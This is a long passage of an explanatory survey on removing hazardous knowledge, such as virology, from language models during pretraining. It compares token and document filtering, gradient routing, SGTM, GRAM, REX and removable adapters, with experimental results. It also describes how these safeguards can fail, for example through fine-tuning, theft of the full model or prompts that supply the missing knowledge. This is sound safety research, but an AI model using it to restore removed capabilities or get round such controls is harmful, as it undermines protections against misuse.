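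The small classifier that filtered the corpus learned from these labels. It combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because the meaning of a word often depends on what follows it. Both were trained on a mixture that was half medical papers. A linear classifier then used the two models' internal activity to score each token. The combined classifier was more accurate than one built on ModernBERT-Large, the larger general-purpose model behind the *Deep Ignorance* classifier, with an F1 of 0.894 against 0.812 on web text.

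The labels describe what a token is about, which is only a proxy for how much it improves a model's knowledge of medicine. Some medical words barely improve it, while some tokens that don't look medical may help. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the classifier could therefore miss influential tokens.

### Two ways to leave a token out

Deleting words from the middle of a sentence would leave ungrammatical text, so Rathi and Radford tried two other methods. The simpler one is loss masking, which drops the flagged tokens from the loss:

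loss = −Σ mₜ × log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model assigned to it. The mask mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. Suppose a sentence reads "The nurse will insert the catheter before noon" and the classifier flags "insert the catheter". The model isn't trained to predict those three words, but they are still in its context when it is trained to predict "before", so it might learn something about catheters from them.

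The other method, removal, uses the same mask and also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. The model then receives "The nurse will", three blanks and "before noon". It can't learn from the hidden words, but it has less context for the harmless ones. Both methods need a small change to the training code, so only document filtering leaves the training procedure entirely unchanged.

To compare filtering tokens with filtering whole documents, Rathi and Radford set their classifiers to remove from 3% to 50% of all tokens and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. They plotted each model's loss on medical text against its loss on biology papers. At any given medical loss, the token-filtered models had a lower biology loss, so filtering tokens removed as much medical capability while preserving more capability in biology. This is the main evidence for filtering tokens,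 and it is stronger than a comparison at a single threshold, where one method might appear better only because its filter was stricter.

In models of up to 521 million parameters, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made filtering roughly ten times less effective, measured in compute. A developer who filters only the last part of the corpus therefore loses much of the benefit.

### Exams and everyday questions

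The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on the two medical exam collections, which made some differences between them easy to miss. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered model on the American licensing questions and the medical part of MMLU, and about the same on everything else. They scored slightly below the baseline in biology, but not noticeably below it in other sciences or the humanities.

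The answers to common health questions differed more. Rathi and Radford say in the text of their paper that token filtering made answers about 4 times less relevant and coherent and 10 times less correct, but their chart caption gives factors of 3 and up to 20. Document filtering had a milder effect. On everyday instructions, the filtered models did almost as well as the baseline, though this comparison comes from a single training run.

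In the sample answers about how adults usually get botulism, the baseline correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The document-filtered model connected botulism to food but named the wrong microbes. The loss-masked model attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The model trained with removal described a form of cell division.

None of the three filtered models gave an answer such as "I don't know." A confident wrong answer to a weapons question might be harmless, or even useful to the developer, but it is a bad response to someone with an ordinary health question. A developer would probably want the model to decline instead.

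### Whether an ignorant model can learn to refuse

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know a subject in order to recognise questions about it. Research on toxic language provides some evidence for this. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which models trained on text with less toxic or harmful material were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the problem is limited to general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without precise knowledge and which they do not expect filtering to prevent.

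Rathi and Radford tested the objection for medicine. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer everyday instructions, then tested them on new examples of both. They repeated the training with three random seeds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the baseline, with no notable rise in refusals of everyday instructions. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the baseline.

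The document-filtered model did badly here. It refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so it had not learned which requests to refuse. It did somewhat better when the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, which suggests the result depends partly on how the developer trains refusals.

Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models succeed because they only have to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, the same models should struggle to tell one removed subject from another. They tested this with 61-million-parameter models and found that token filtering made it much harder to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers. A developer who removed several hazardous subjects could probably still train the model to refuse them all, but might not be able to give it different rules for each.

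Refusals also help when a user supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt, an attack that filtering does not stop. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this weakness could be useful when the developer controls access to the model, because the developer could connect a database of dual-use information for trusted users only.

### What developers disclose

Filtering already has official support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it effective against some undesired capabilities, but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as difficulties. Most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, but it is much harder to find out what they remove.

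OpenAI gave one of the more specific descriptions of its filtering in August 2025, in the model card for an open-weights release. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the card as saying that OpenAI filtered harmful content from the pre-training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI reused its existing filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. For its newer flagship model, the *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", which could refer to removing spam, virology or many other kinds of content. The *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also credits the composition of the pre-training data with helping improve the model's alignment (how well it behaves as intended), which is a different aim from removing hazardous knowledge.

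Other developers' documents have a different emphasis. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes pre-training on a general-purpose corpus, followed by training on demonstrations of correct refusals. It also describes filters on the requests customers send through xAI's own service. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the pre-training text for safety, but the categories it names are personal data and "not safe for work" content. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

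O'Brien and colleagues reviewed statements from several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and found that none of the developers specified exactly what they had filtered, how much they had removed or how they had judged the result. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pre-training for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether commercial filters resemble the ones in the published experiments or work as well.

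Developers of biological models have been more exact about what they exclude. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. These exclusions are easier to specify because sequence databases usually record which organism each entry came from, whereas web pages aren't labeled by whether they would help someone grow a virus.

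## The case for confining hazardous knowledge during training

When a filter misses hazardous text, what the model learns from it spreads through the same parameters as everything else, so the developer can't easily remove it afterwards. Gradient routing keeps all the text in training but lets labelled hazardous documents update only a small reserved part of the network, which the developer can delete.

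### Arguments for routing over filtering

Filtering could use the same labels as gradient routing, so gradient routing needs some benefit to justify its extra complexity. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024), base their case mainly on absorption. They suggest that training on labelled documents builds features (patterns of internal activity that help predict text on the subject) in the reserved part of the model. When the model later trains on a document that the labeller missed, the reserved part is still running, so its features already help with the predictions. This lowers the loss on that document and reduces the pressure on the other parameters to develop the same features.

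This explanation fits the failure of an earlier design called DEMix, which gives each type of text its own block in every layer and runs only one block at a time. When Cloud and colleagues deleted DEMix's block for the unwanted subject, the model lost its knowledge of the subject only if every example had a label. Unlabelled examples ran through the other block, which therefore learned the subject too.

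Confining hazardous knowledge may also help when dangerous and legitimate subjects overlap. Much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so a data filter narrow enough to keep the model useful to biologists would leave that knowledge in. Cloud and colleagues suggest that gradient routing could in principle remove a more limited set of abilities, though they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably damage others that depend on it. They also suggest that a developer could monitor the part of the model reserved for hazardous knowledge while the model runs, since strong activity there would indicate that someone was using the hazardous capability.

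Roland and colleagues put more weight on the extra training runs that separate filtered models require. With four removable modules, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations of subjects. Fine-tuning a single filtered model on the hazardous subject would also save training runs, but Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning may teach a subject less effectively than including it in pre-training.

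The main reply is that filtering works better when the labels are complete or nearly complete. The experiments support this for complete labels. When every unwanted story had a label, filtering resisted retraining better than any other method Cloud and colleagues tested. Shilov and colleagues dispute the claim for nearly complete labels, because in their Spanish experiment filtering fell behind on forgetting as soon as the labels missed a small share of the Spanish. Even then, the filtered models predicted English better. Filtering also did better on general knowledge in the Wikipedia experiment, where SGTM had a compute penalty of about 5%.

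Gradient routing also creates a security problem that filtering avoids. Until the developer deletes the reserved parameters, the developer's servers hold the full model, and anyone who stole that copy would get the hazardous knowledge.

### The original method

Training software calculates gradients by backpropagation. It starts from the loss and works backwards through the network, using the chain rule to find how much each activation (an intermediate number that the network computes) affected the result. Cloud and colleagues add a weight α to each connection along the way:

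routed gradient at v = Σᵤ α(v,u) × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

Here v is an activation, and the sum runs over the later activations u that depend on it directly. When every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 stops the gradient at that connection, so the connection contributes nothing to the updates of earlier parameters. The developer can choose different α values for each training example based on its label. These values apply only in the backward pass, so they don't change how the model computes its predictions.

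In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half, with a penalty that discouraged the network from using more numbers than necessary. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

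Routing a narrow set of examples can also capture related material. Researchers routed the gradients for a single token, "California", to one dimension of the internal activity in layers 6 to 18 of a language model with 303 million parameters. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

To remove a subject, they use a sequence called expand, route, ablate:

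1. They add new, randomly initialised neurons to certain layers.
2. They train the model from scratch. On selected tokens in forget-set text, they reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning. A negative rate moves the original neurons away from predicting the token.
3. They delete the new neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on retain-set text to repair the damage.

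The researchers first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, which made up 20% of the data. The method performed well when labels were missing, but the model got worse at the remaining stories in proportion to how much text was routed.

The larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers picked 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus", "RNA", "vaccine" and "cell", rather than labelling documents. They routed these tokens to 80 neurons in the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) of each of the first eight layers. After ablating those neurons, they fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general web text. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two documents from the WMDP biology collection and recorded the lowest loss it reached on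 other documents from the same collection.

| Test text | Loss before ablation | Loss after ablation | Loss after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology documents | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| The same, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.57 | 4.21 | 2.74 |
| General web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

Ablation alone was no use, because it raised the loss on general text even more than the loss on biology. The selective effect appeared only after the repair, when loss was 0.03 higher than before ablation on general text and 0.18 higher on hazardous biology. Leaving the routed words out of the measurement barely changed this gap, so the effect extended well beyond them. The gap is moderate. If b is 0.1 in the power law that relates loss to compute, the rise in biology loss from 2.60 to 2.78 is like losing about half the training compute. The results compare the model only with itself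 before ablation, so they do not show how a filtered model of the same size would have done.

### Selective gradient masking

SGTM, Shilov and colleagues' version of gradient routing, reserves parameters in every layer of the network. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP with hidden units. In the Wikipedia model, they reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. The forget parameters are the weights into and out of those units and the corresponding weights for the reserved head. All other parameters, normally including the embeddings, are retain parameters.

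The training text goes into three pools, and each has its own rule:

| Pool | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget: confidently labelled as hazardous | Whole network active | Software sets the gradients of all retain parameters to zero | Forget only |
| Unlabelled: uncertain | Whole network active | Ordinary | Both |
| Retain: confidently labelled as harmless | Software sets the forget parameters to zero | Ordinary | Retain only |

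For a document in the forget pool, the model predicts with the whole network, and the software calculates every gradient. It then discards the gradients for the retain parameters before the optimiser applies the updates. Because the retain parameters still contribute to the predictions, the forget parameters only have to learn what the rest of the network lacks. Shilov and colleagues compare this to training an adapter on top of a frozen model.

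When training ends, the developer permanently sets the forget parameters to zero. The rule for the retain pool prepares the model for this step by switching off the forget parameters during training on some harmless text. Otherwise, the retain parameters could come to depend on the forget parameters for ordinary text, and the model would get worse at everything after this step.

Most of the text goes into the unlabelled pool. For Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues put the articles labelled as biology into the forget pool, a random 10% of the others into the retain pool, and the remaining 90% into the unlabelled pool. For the children's stories, the retain pool held 25% of the English when the labels were perfect. A developer would therefore need confident "harmless" labels for only a small part of the corpus. Hazardous text that the labeller misses will probably end up in the unlabelled pool,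 where the method relies on absorption to steer what the model learns from it.

### Why masking parameter gradients works better

In the original method, the mask acts on the gradients of activations, while SGTM masks the gradients of parameters. A very small network shows why this matters. Suppose an input x feeds one retain unit and one forget unit, which together produce an output y:

r = a × x  f = b × x  y = c × r + d × f

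Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to y. For a hazardous example, the two methods give these gradients:

| Gradient for | Ordinary training | Mask on the retain activation | Mask on the retain parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, into the retain unit | δcx | 0 | 0 |
| c, out of the retain unit | δr | δr | 0 |
| b, into the forget unit | δdx | δdx | δdx |
| d, out of the forget unit | δf | δf | δf |
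| x, passed back to earlier layers | δ(ac + bd) | δbd | δ(ac + bd) |

With a mask on the activation, c still learns from the hazardous example because its gradient depends on δ and r, which the mask does not block. In a full-size network, c corresponds to the weights that carry the output of the MLP and the attention heads back into the rest of the model. Some hazardous knowledge can therefore end up in weights that the developer keeps.

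As the last row shows, the second problem is that the activation mask also removes the term ac from the gradient that earlier layers receive. All the parameters in those layers, including the forget parameters, are then trained incorrectly, as though the retain unit had no effect on the output. SGTM discards gradients only after backpropagation has finished, so the parameters it does update receive the correct gradients. The original method also masked only a few layers, so training on hazardous text could still change all the others.

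Shilov and colleagues tested several variants on the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model. The original gradient routing gave about the same trade-off between forgetting biology and retaining other knowledge as filtering out only biology articles, but the model learned so slowly that its final losses roughly matched those the filtered model had reached after 20% of its run. Switching off the retain parameters in the forward pass for biology text gave a similar trade-off and also wasted compute, but less.

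They also tried two looser versions of SGTM. One let biology text update the output weights of the MLP and attention layers, and the other also let it update the remaining attention weights. Both scored better than full SGTM on non-biology text, but their overall trade-off was worse than that of full SGTM or either filter they tried. This suggests that the leak through the output weights matters in practice.

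All the variants reserved the same number of heads and hidden units. Cloud and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to such choices, so a version tuned separately might have done better. But the Spanish results also favor SGTM. Models trained with it lost more Spanish and predicted English better than those trained with the original method, whatever share of the labels was missing.

### What the full model knows before ablation

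SGTM could in principle produce two models from one training run, a full version for trusted users and an ablated one for everyone else. With the default settings, however, the full version is poor at biology. An ordinary model trained with 15% of the baseline's compute would match it on the subject, which is a compute penalty of 85%. This is unsurprising, since labelled biology text can update only one attention head and 1.6% of the hidden units in each layer.

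Shilov and colleagues then let biology text update the embeddings and the MLP output weights as well. The penalty before ablation fell to 30%, and general knowledge was about 1% better than the baseline. After ablation, the penalty on biology was 88%, compared with 99% for the default version and 95% for the filter that removed only biology.

Looser masking may not be the only reason the full model improved. The researchers also increased the number of reserved hidden units in each layer from 64 to 256 and added more general text to the retain pool. They call the results early findings. So far, a developer using SGTM must choose between a full model that performs well on the hazardous subject and ablation that removes that knowledge as thoroughly as data filtering would.

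### GRAM's modules

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM to serve different users from one model, so the full version matters as much as the reduced ones. They keep an ordinary MLP in each layer, called the core MLP, and place one small auxiliary MLP beside it for each hazardous subject. The outputs are added together:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the core MLP, which always runs. The others are auxiliary modules, each with a switch m that is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. In the 800-million-parameter model, the core MLP has 6,400 hidden units per layer and each auxiliary module has 640, or about 49 million parameters across all layers. The attention layers and embeddings belong to the core, so they remain whichever modules the developer removes.

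During training, the label on each batch of text sets the switches and decides what the batch may update:

- On a core batch, the core runs and learns. With a probability called core robustness, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns.
- On an auxiliary batch about virology, for example, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns, and the core learns with a probability called auxiliary spread.
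- On an unlabelled batch, everything runs and learns. This rule applies only in the experiment with missing labels.

Another setting controls how often each hazardous subject appears in training. In the 800-million-parameter runs, the researchers sampled auxiliary text at three or four times its share of the data, and used less core text to keep total compute the same.

SGTM never lets text from the forget pool update the retain parameters, but in GRAM's virology experiment about half the labelled virology batches also updated the core. Roland and colleagues allow this because hazardous text also contains general knowledge that improves the core's performance.

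### Tuning the two probabilities

Roland and colleagues varied each probability on children's stories, with four topics as the removable subjects. They held core robustness at 0.5 while they changed auxiliary spread, and auxiliary spread at 0.3 while they changed core robustness. The figures below are compute ratios averaged over three runs:

| Setting | Core stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
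|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary spread 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Auxiliary spread 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Core robustness 0 | 0.98 with all modules off, 0.87 with one on | 1.05 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Core robustness 1 | 0.79 with all modules off | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

More auxiliary spread improves the model on every subject, including those the developer wants to remove. At a spread of 1, a little fine-tuning restores almost everything the deletion removed. A spread of 0 gives the lowest ratio on removed topics, below the 0.78 of a model trained on filtered text. Part of that apparent forgetting is probably general weakness, since the model with a spread of 0 scored 0.90 on core stories and the filtered model scored 0.96.

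Core robustness determines how well the core performs with modules on or off. At 0, the modules never train on core text, and switching one on makes the model worse at ordinary stories. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the core scores about 0.93 either way. At 1, a module always runs alongside the core during training, so the core comes to depend on it and its score drops sharply when all modules are off.

The researchers recommend a spread of 0.3 to 0.5 and a robustness of 0.2 to 0.5. With a spread of 0.3 and a robustness of 0.5, one GRAM model scored close to five separately filtered models. It scored 0.94 on core stories, 0.95 on retained topics and 0.77 on removed topics, compared with 0.96, 0.96 and 0.78 for filtering. Raising a module's weight from 0 to 1 gradually restores performance on its subject to the baseline's level without changing core performance.

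The method can handle more than four subjects. In a separate test with 4 to 20 removable topics, the core ratio stayed at about 0.88 and the ratio on retained topics at about 0.9. Removed topics scored between 0.65 and 0.74, and their scores rose a little as topics were added, which Roland and colleagues attribute to having less text for each topic.

### Engineering problems

Implementing GRAM's batch rules takes care. Large batches rarely fit in memory, so training software usually adds up the gradients from several small batches before each update. If one small batch is about virology and the next is general text, the virology module can receive gradients from both. The simple solution is to use only batches that follow the same rule in each update, but then a single update no longer reflects the overall mixture of text.

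Roland and colleagues found a way to mix small batches of different kinds of data in one training step. For each batch, they freeze the modules that should not learn from it but still let them contribute to the predictions. At 200 million parameters, this raised GRAM's ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects almost unchanged. An ordinary model also improved with mixed batches, from 0.76 to 1.00, so much of the gain probably comes from the mixing. Each figure is from a single run.

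The GRAM paper acknowledges that putting the method into production would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. It also leaves open whether later training stages, such as instruction tuning, would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Both SGTM and GRAM require the developer to train a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to models that have already learned the hazardous subject. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which split each MLP into many small networks called experts. A router chooses a few experts to process each token. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the models used in the paper, each of the 40 layers has 256 experts and uses eight of them for each token.

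REX has four stages:

1. The researchers count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer they copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and they scale down the originals to weaken the knowledge there.
2. They continue training. Hazardous text updates only the copies, while general text updates only the original experts and runs without the copies. The router learns from both, with two extra loss terms that steer hazardous tokens towards the copies and keep general tokens away. Attention and the other shared parameters stay frozen.
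3. They take out the copies and apply RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction.
4. They put the copies back for instruction training, then take them out again to make the public version.

After the third stage, the full Qwen3.5 model scored 80.8% on the WMDP biology questions, and removing the copies cut this to 32.4% (guessing would score 25%). Its score on the general MMLU test fell from 80.1% to 77.2%. Across three models, biology and health questions accounted for well over half of the MMLU loss relative to the original models, although they make up 15% of the test. The results were weaker for cybersecurity on Gemma 4, where removing the copies lowered both the hazard score and the score on school mathematics problems by 9.5 points. Later instruction training restored most of the mathematics score.

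The copied experts hold less of the hazardous knowledge than these figures suggest. In another model, Intern-S2, removing them after the second stage lowered the score on hazardous biology from 79.4% to 64.3%. The RMU cleanup, a conventional unlearning step, then lowered it to 29.6% and so accounted for more than two-thirds of the total drop. The copies did hold some of this knowledge, since removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score at about 79%.

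Jin and colleagues argue that removal by REX lasts longer than ordinary unlearning. After training on 250 million tokens of instruction data that excluded life-science material, the public version of Qwen3.5 scored 42.8% on hazardous biology, while a version treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But the REX model kept its copies until the end of that training, so they could absorb any hazardous knowledge that came back. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies, so any hazardous knowledge they train into it would have to go into the remaining parameters. This comparison doesn't show how quickly the knowledge would return in that case.

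### Removing individual facts

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) takes a related approach. Roland and colleagues describe it as using sparse masks to assign specific facts to parameters that a developer can later delete. It handles many individual facts, whereas GRAM separates a few broad subjects. GRAM also limits how often labelled hazardous text can update the shared parameters. Roland and colleagues expect this to give better isolation, but they do not test the two methods against each other. Ghosal and colleagues evaluated their method at only one model size, so it is also unclear how well it would work in larger models.

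## The case for filtering first and adding adapters afterwards

Adapters could let one filtered model serve users with different needs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs a model with advanced virology knowledge, while other users should get a model without it. The developer could train an adapter on the virology text that the filter removed and attach it only for the laboratory, which would avoid training a second model.

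Roland and colleagues call this approach FT-LoRA and treat it as the closest rival to GRAM. Its main advantage is that text labelled as hazardous never updates the base model, whereas GRAM lets some of that text update the core. Because the base is already finished, the developer can also train the adapter later or on more secure computers.

The approach could also mean that false alarms, where the filter removes harmless text by mistake, do less harm. An adapter trained on everything the filter removed would give trusted users the capabilities learned from that harmless text, though everyone else would still go without them. Roland and colleagues did not test this, since their comparison used accurate labels.

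Developers of access controls for private data had already used adapters in a similar way. In *AdapterSwap* (2024), the developer sorts documents by who may read them and trains one adapter on each group. For each question, a statistical model compares the question with sample documents from every group and picks the relevant adapters. *SEQR* (2025) points out that the developer can quickly retrain a single adapter if some of its documents must later be deleted. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) adds "defended" adapters, trained on masked or deliberately noisy versions of the private data, and a gate that chooses which adapters to load for each request.

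AdapterSwap starts from an ordinary pre-trained model. This works for private documents because they weren't in the model's training data. But an ordinary model has already learned a good deal of virology before any adapter is attached, so hazardous material has to be filtered out of the pre-training data first.

### How low-rank adaptation works

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by matrices of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in such a matrix. Low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original matrix W₀ and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

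W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B, which together hold r × (d + k) numbers instead of the d × k in W₀.

In the 800-million-parameter GRAM experiment, for example, the larger matrices are 6,400 by 1,600, with 10.24 million weights each. The adapters had a rank of about 128, so A and B together have 128 × (6,400 + 1,600), or about 1.02 million, parameters for each matrix. Roland and colleagues adapted the two MLP matrices in each of the 24 layers, but not the attention weights. This adds about 49 million parameters per subject, the same as one GRAM module.

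The saving limits what the adapter can learn, because BA can change a layer's output in at most r independent directions. The LoRA paper hypothesizes that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only a low-rank change.

At the start of training, A usually holds small random numbers and B holds zeros, as *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, explains. Their product is then zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes it. A developer can add a finished BA to W₀ permanently, and the model runs as fast as before. For access control it is more useful to keep them apart and compute the output for an input x as:

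y = W₀x + t × BAx

Setting t to 1 attaches the adapter, setting it to 0 detaches it, and values in between give partial access. When Roland and colleagues raised t from 0 to 1 for the virology adapter, the compute ratio on virology rose steadily to about 0.95, while performance on core text stayed the same. GRAM's virology module reached about 0.98 in the same test.

### Mixing core data into adapter training

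Roland and colleagues train the base on core data alone, freeze it, and then train each adapter on one hazardous subject mixed with more core text. The frozen weights can't get worse at general text, but an attached adapter changes the model's output on every input, including recipes and computer code. Without core text in its training, nothing would keep the adapter from making those outputs worse. Including the earlier kind of data in later training is called rehearsal.

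The developer controls the mixture with the core-auxiliary ratio, the number of core batches for each batch on the hazardous subject. On children's stories, raising the core-auxiliary ratio increased the core compute ratio from 0.82 to 0.90 but lowered the compute ratio on retained topics from 1.06 to 0.90. The compute ratio on removed topics stayed between about 0.69 and 0.74. Unlike GRAM's auxiliary spread, the core-auxiliary ratio doesn't let a developer accept weaker forgetting in return for better performance elsewhere, because the base never trains on the labelled hazardous text.

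### The comparison on children's stories

The first comparison used SimpleStories, a collection of about two million machine-written stories, each labeled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues made the first four topics in alphabetical order (deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions) removable. For each method, they tested five versions of a 26-million-parameter model, one with no removable topic and four with one topic each. The labels were complete, and the figures are compute ratios averaged over the five versions and three training runs.

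| Method | Core stories | Retained topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, five separate models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Filtered base plus adapters (FT-LoRA) | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Filtered base, full copy fine-tuned per topic (FT-Full) | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

FT-LoRA has a lower ratio than filtering on removed topics (0.69 against 0.78), more likely because it is a weaker model overall than because it forgets better. It also did worse on core stories, and the filtered models had never trained on the removed topics either. DEMix is an extreme case, with the lowest ratio on removed topics because it learned little about anything.

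Some of FT-LoRA's weakness probably comes from the training schedule. Every method except filtering had the same total compute, so training the adapters left less compute for training the base. If the topics are similar in size, four of them would make up about 8% of the stories. The adapter phase uses two core batches for every topic batch, so it would take about a quarter of all training. FT-Full uses the same schedule without low-rank matrices and also did poorly on core stories, which suggests that low rank was not the main cause.

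The adapters controlled the topics as intended. When the alien adapter was attached, FT-LoRA continued the whirring-noise prompt with an alien stepping out of a small ship. When the adapter was detached, the boy found a time machine full of flying books.

### The comparison on four dual-use subjects

The adapters' disadvantage on core text largely disappeared at 800 million parameters. The models trained on about 16 billion core tokens, mostly educational web pages and computer code, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, an uncommon programming language, stood in for a specialised or proprietary codebase.

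Filtering had an average core ratio of 0.99. GRAM and FT-LoRA came close to filtering on core text, retained subjects and removed subjects. Roland and colleagues report that both did better than filtering on retained subjects. The adapters also resisted later fine-tuning about as well as filtering.

The adapters may have done better here than on the stories because hazardous text was a smaller share of the data. The four subjects made up 1% of the data, and the researchers used one core batch per subject batch, so the adapter phase would have taken about 2.5% of the training tokens. The base model therefore lost very little training. Roland and colleagues expected adding a subject late in training to hurt general performance more than it did, and they warn that the methods' results may diverge when hazardous text makes up more of the data.

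GRAM and FT-LoRA may differ more than their close result suggests. GRAM's 800-million-parameter models did not use the mixed batches that improve its performance on retained subjects, so its scores on those subjects are probably slightly too low. In the single-run test of mixed batches at 200 million parameters, GRAM scored 0.99 on core text, 1.11 on retained subjects and 0.69 on removed ones. FT-LoRA scored 0.94, 0.90 and 0.61. Its adapters added less capability in each subject, but the model was also less capable in that subject once they were detached.

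### Whether the shape of the module matters

GRAM and FT-LoRA use different types of module and train them at different stages. To separate the effects of these two differences, Roland and colleagues built 100-million-parameter models with all four combinations of module type and training method. They gave every combination the same compute, and each module had 10% as many parameters as the core MLP.

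Changing the type of module made little difference to the results, while changing the training method made more. A developer could therefore use low-rank adapters inside GRAM, or small MLPs on a filtered base, and expect the training method to largely determine the results. However, every example in this experiment was correctly labeled, and later work on reinforcement learning found that the type of module can matter when some examples train two modules at once.

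### Attaching several adapters at once

A trusted user may need more than one subject. With several adapters attached, the model adds their outputs together:

y = W₀x + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x + B₃A₃x + B₄A₄x

When Roland and colleagues attached all four adapters, performance fell in every category, including core text and virology. GRAM's virology performance stayed the same whether its virology module ran alone or with the other three. This is surprising, because GRAM had never trained with all its modules active in that experiment either.

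Roland and colleagues cannot clearly explain why GRAM's modules combine better than adapters do. One possibility is that several adapters learn the same adjustment. Three of the four subjects consist of academic papers, so each of those adapters may learn a general shift towards academic prose, and attaching them together would apply it three times. In GRAM, some hazardous batches also update the core, which could learn that shift once for all the modules. No experiment has yet tested this explanation.

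A developer could avoid the problem by training a separate adapter for every combination of subjects. Four subjects would need 15 adapters, but ten would need 1,023. The developer could also choose adapters for each question, as AdapterSwap does. That would leave out irrelevant adapters, but a question about the security of software in a nuclear plant would still need two adapters added together.

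### Limited capacity and inherited errors

Low-rank adapters may also struggle with larger subjects. Roland and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that such adapters may lack the capacity to learn at the scale of pre-training. They also acknowledge that their own experiment favours adapters, because it has little text on each subject and uses it only once. In their 800-million-parameter model, each adapter had about 49 million parameters to learn from about 40 million tokens. Biology's share of Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia corpus was about 15 times that of any subject in the GRAM experiment.

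This limit may have shown up in the story experiment, where fine-tuning a full copy of the model for each topic gave a ratio of 1.03 on retained topics, against 0.93 for adapters trained with the same mixture of data. Raising the rank brings adapters closer to full fine-tuning, as the LoRA paper explains, but it also makes them larger. For a matrix of 6,400 by 1,600, an adapter of rank 1,280 holds as many numbers as the matrix.

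The more serious weakness for a developer with unreliable labels is that the base model trains on all the dangerous text the labels miss, and detaching an adapter doesn't remove what the base learned. With half the labels missing, FT-LoRA forgot no more than ordinary filtering, while GRAM forgot considerably more.

As with GRAM, it is unclear how well adapters would work if the developer later trained the base model to follow instructions or refuse requests. Each adapter learns to correct the base model as it was when the adapter was trained, and those corrections may not work as well after the base model's weights change.

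### Gradient routing with a pair of adapters

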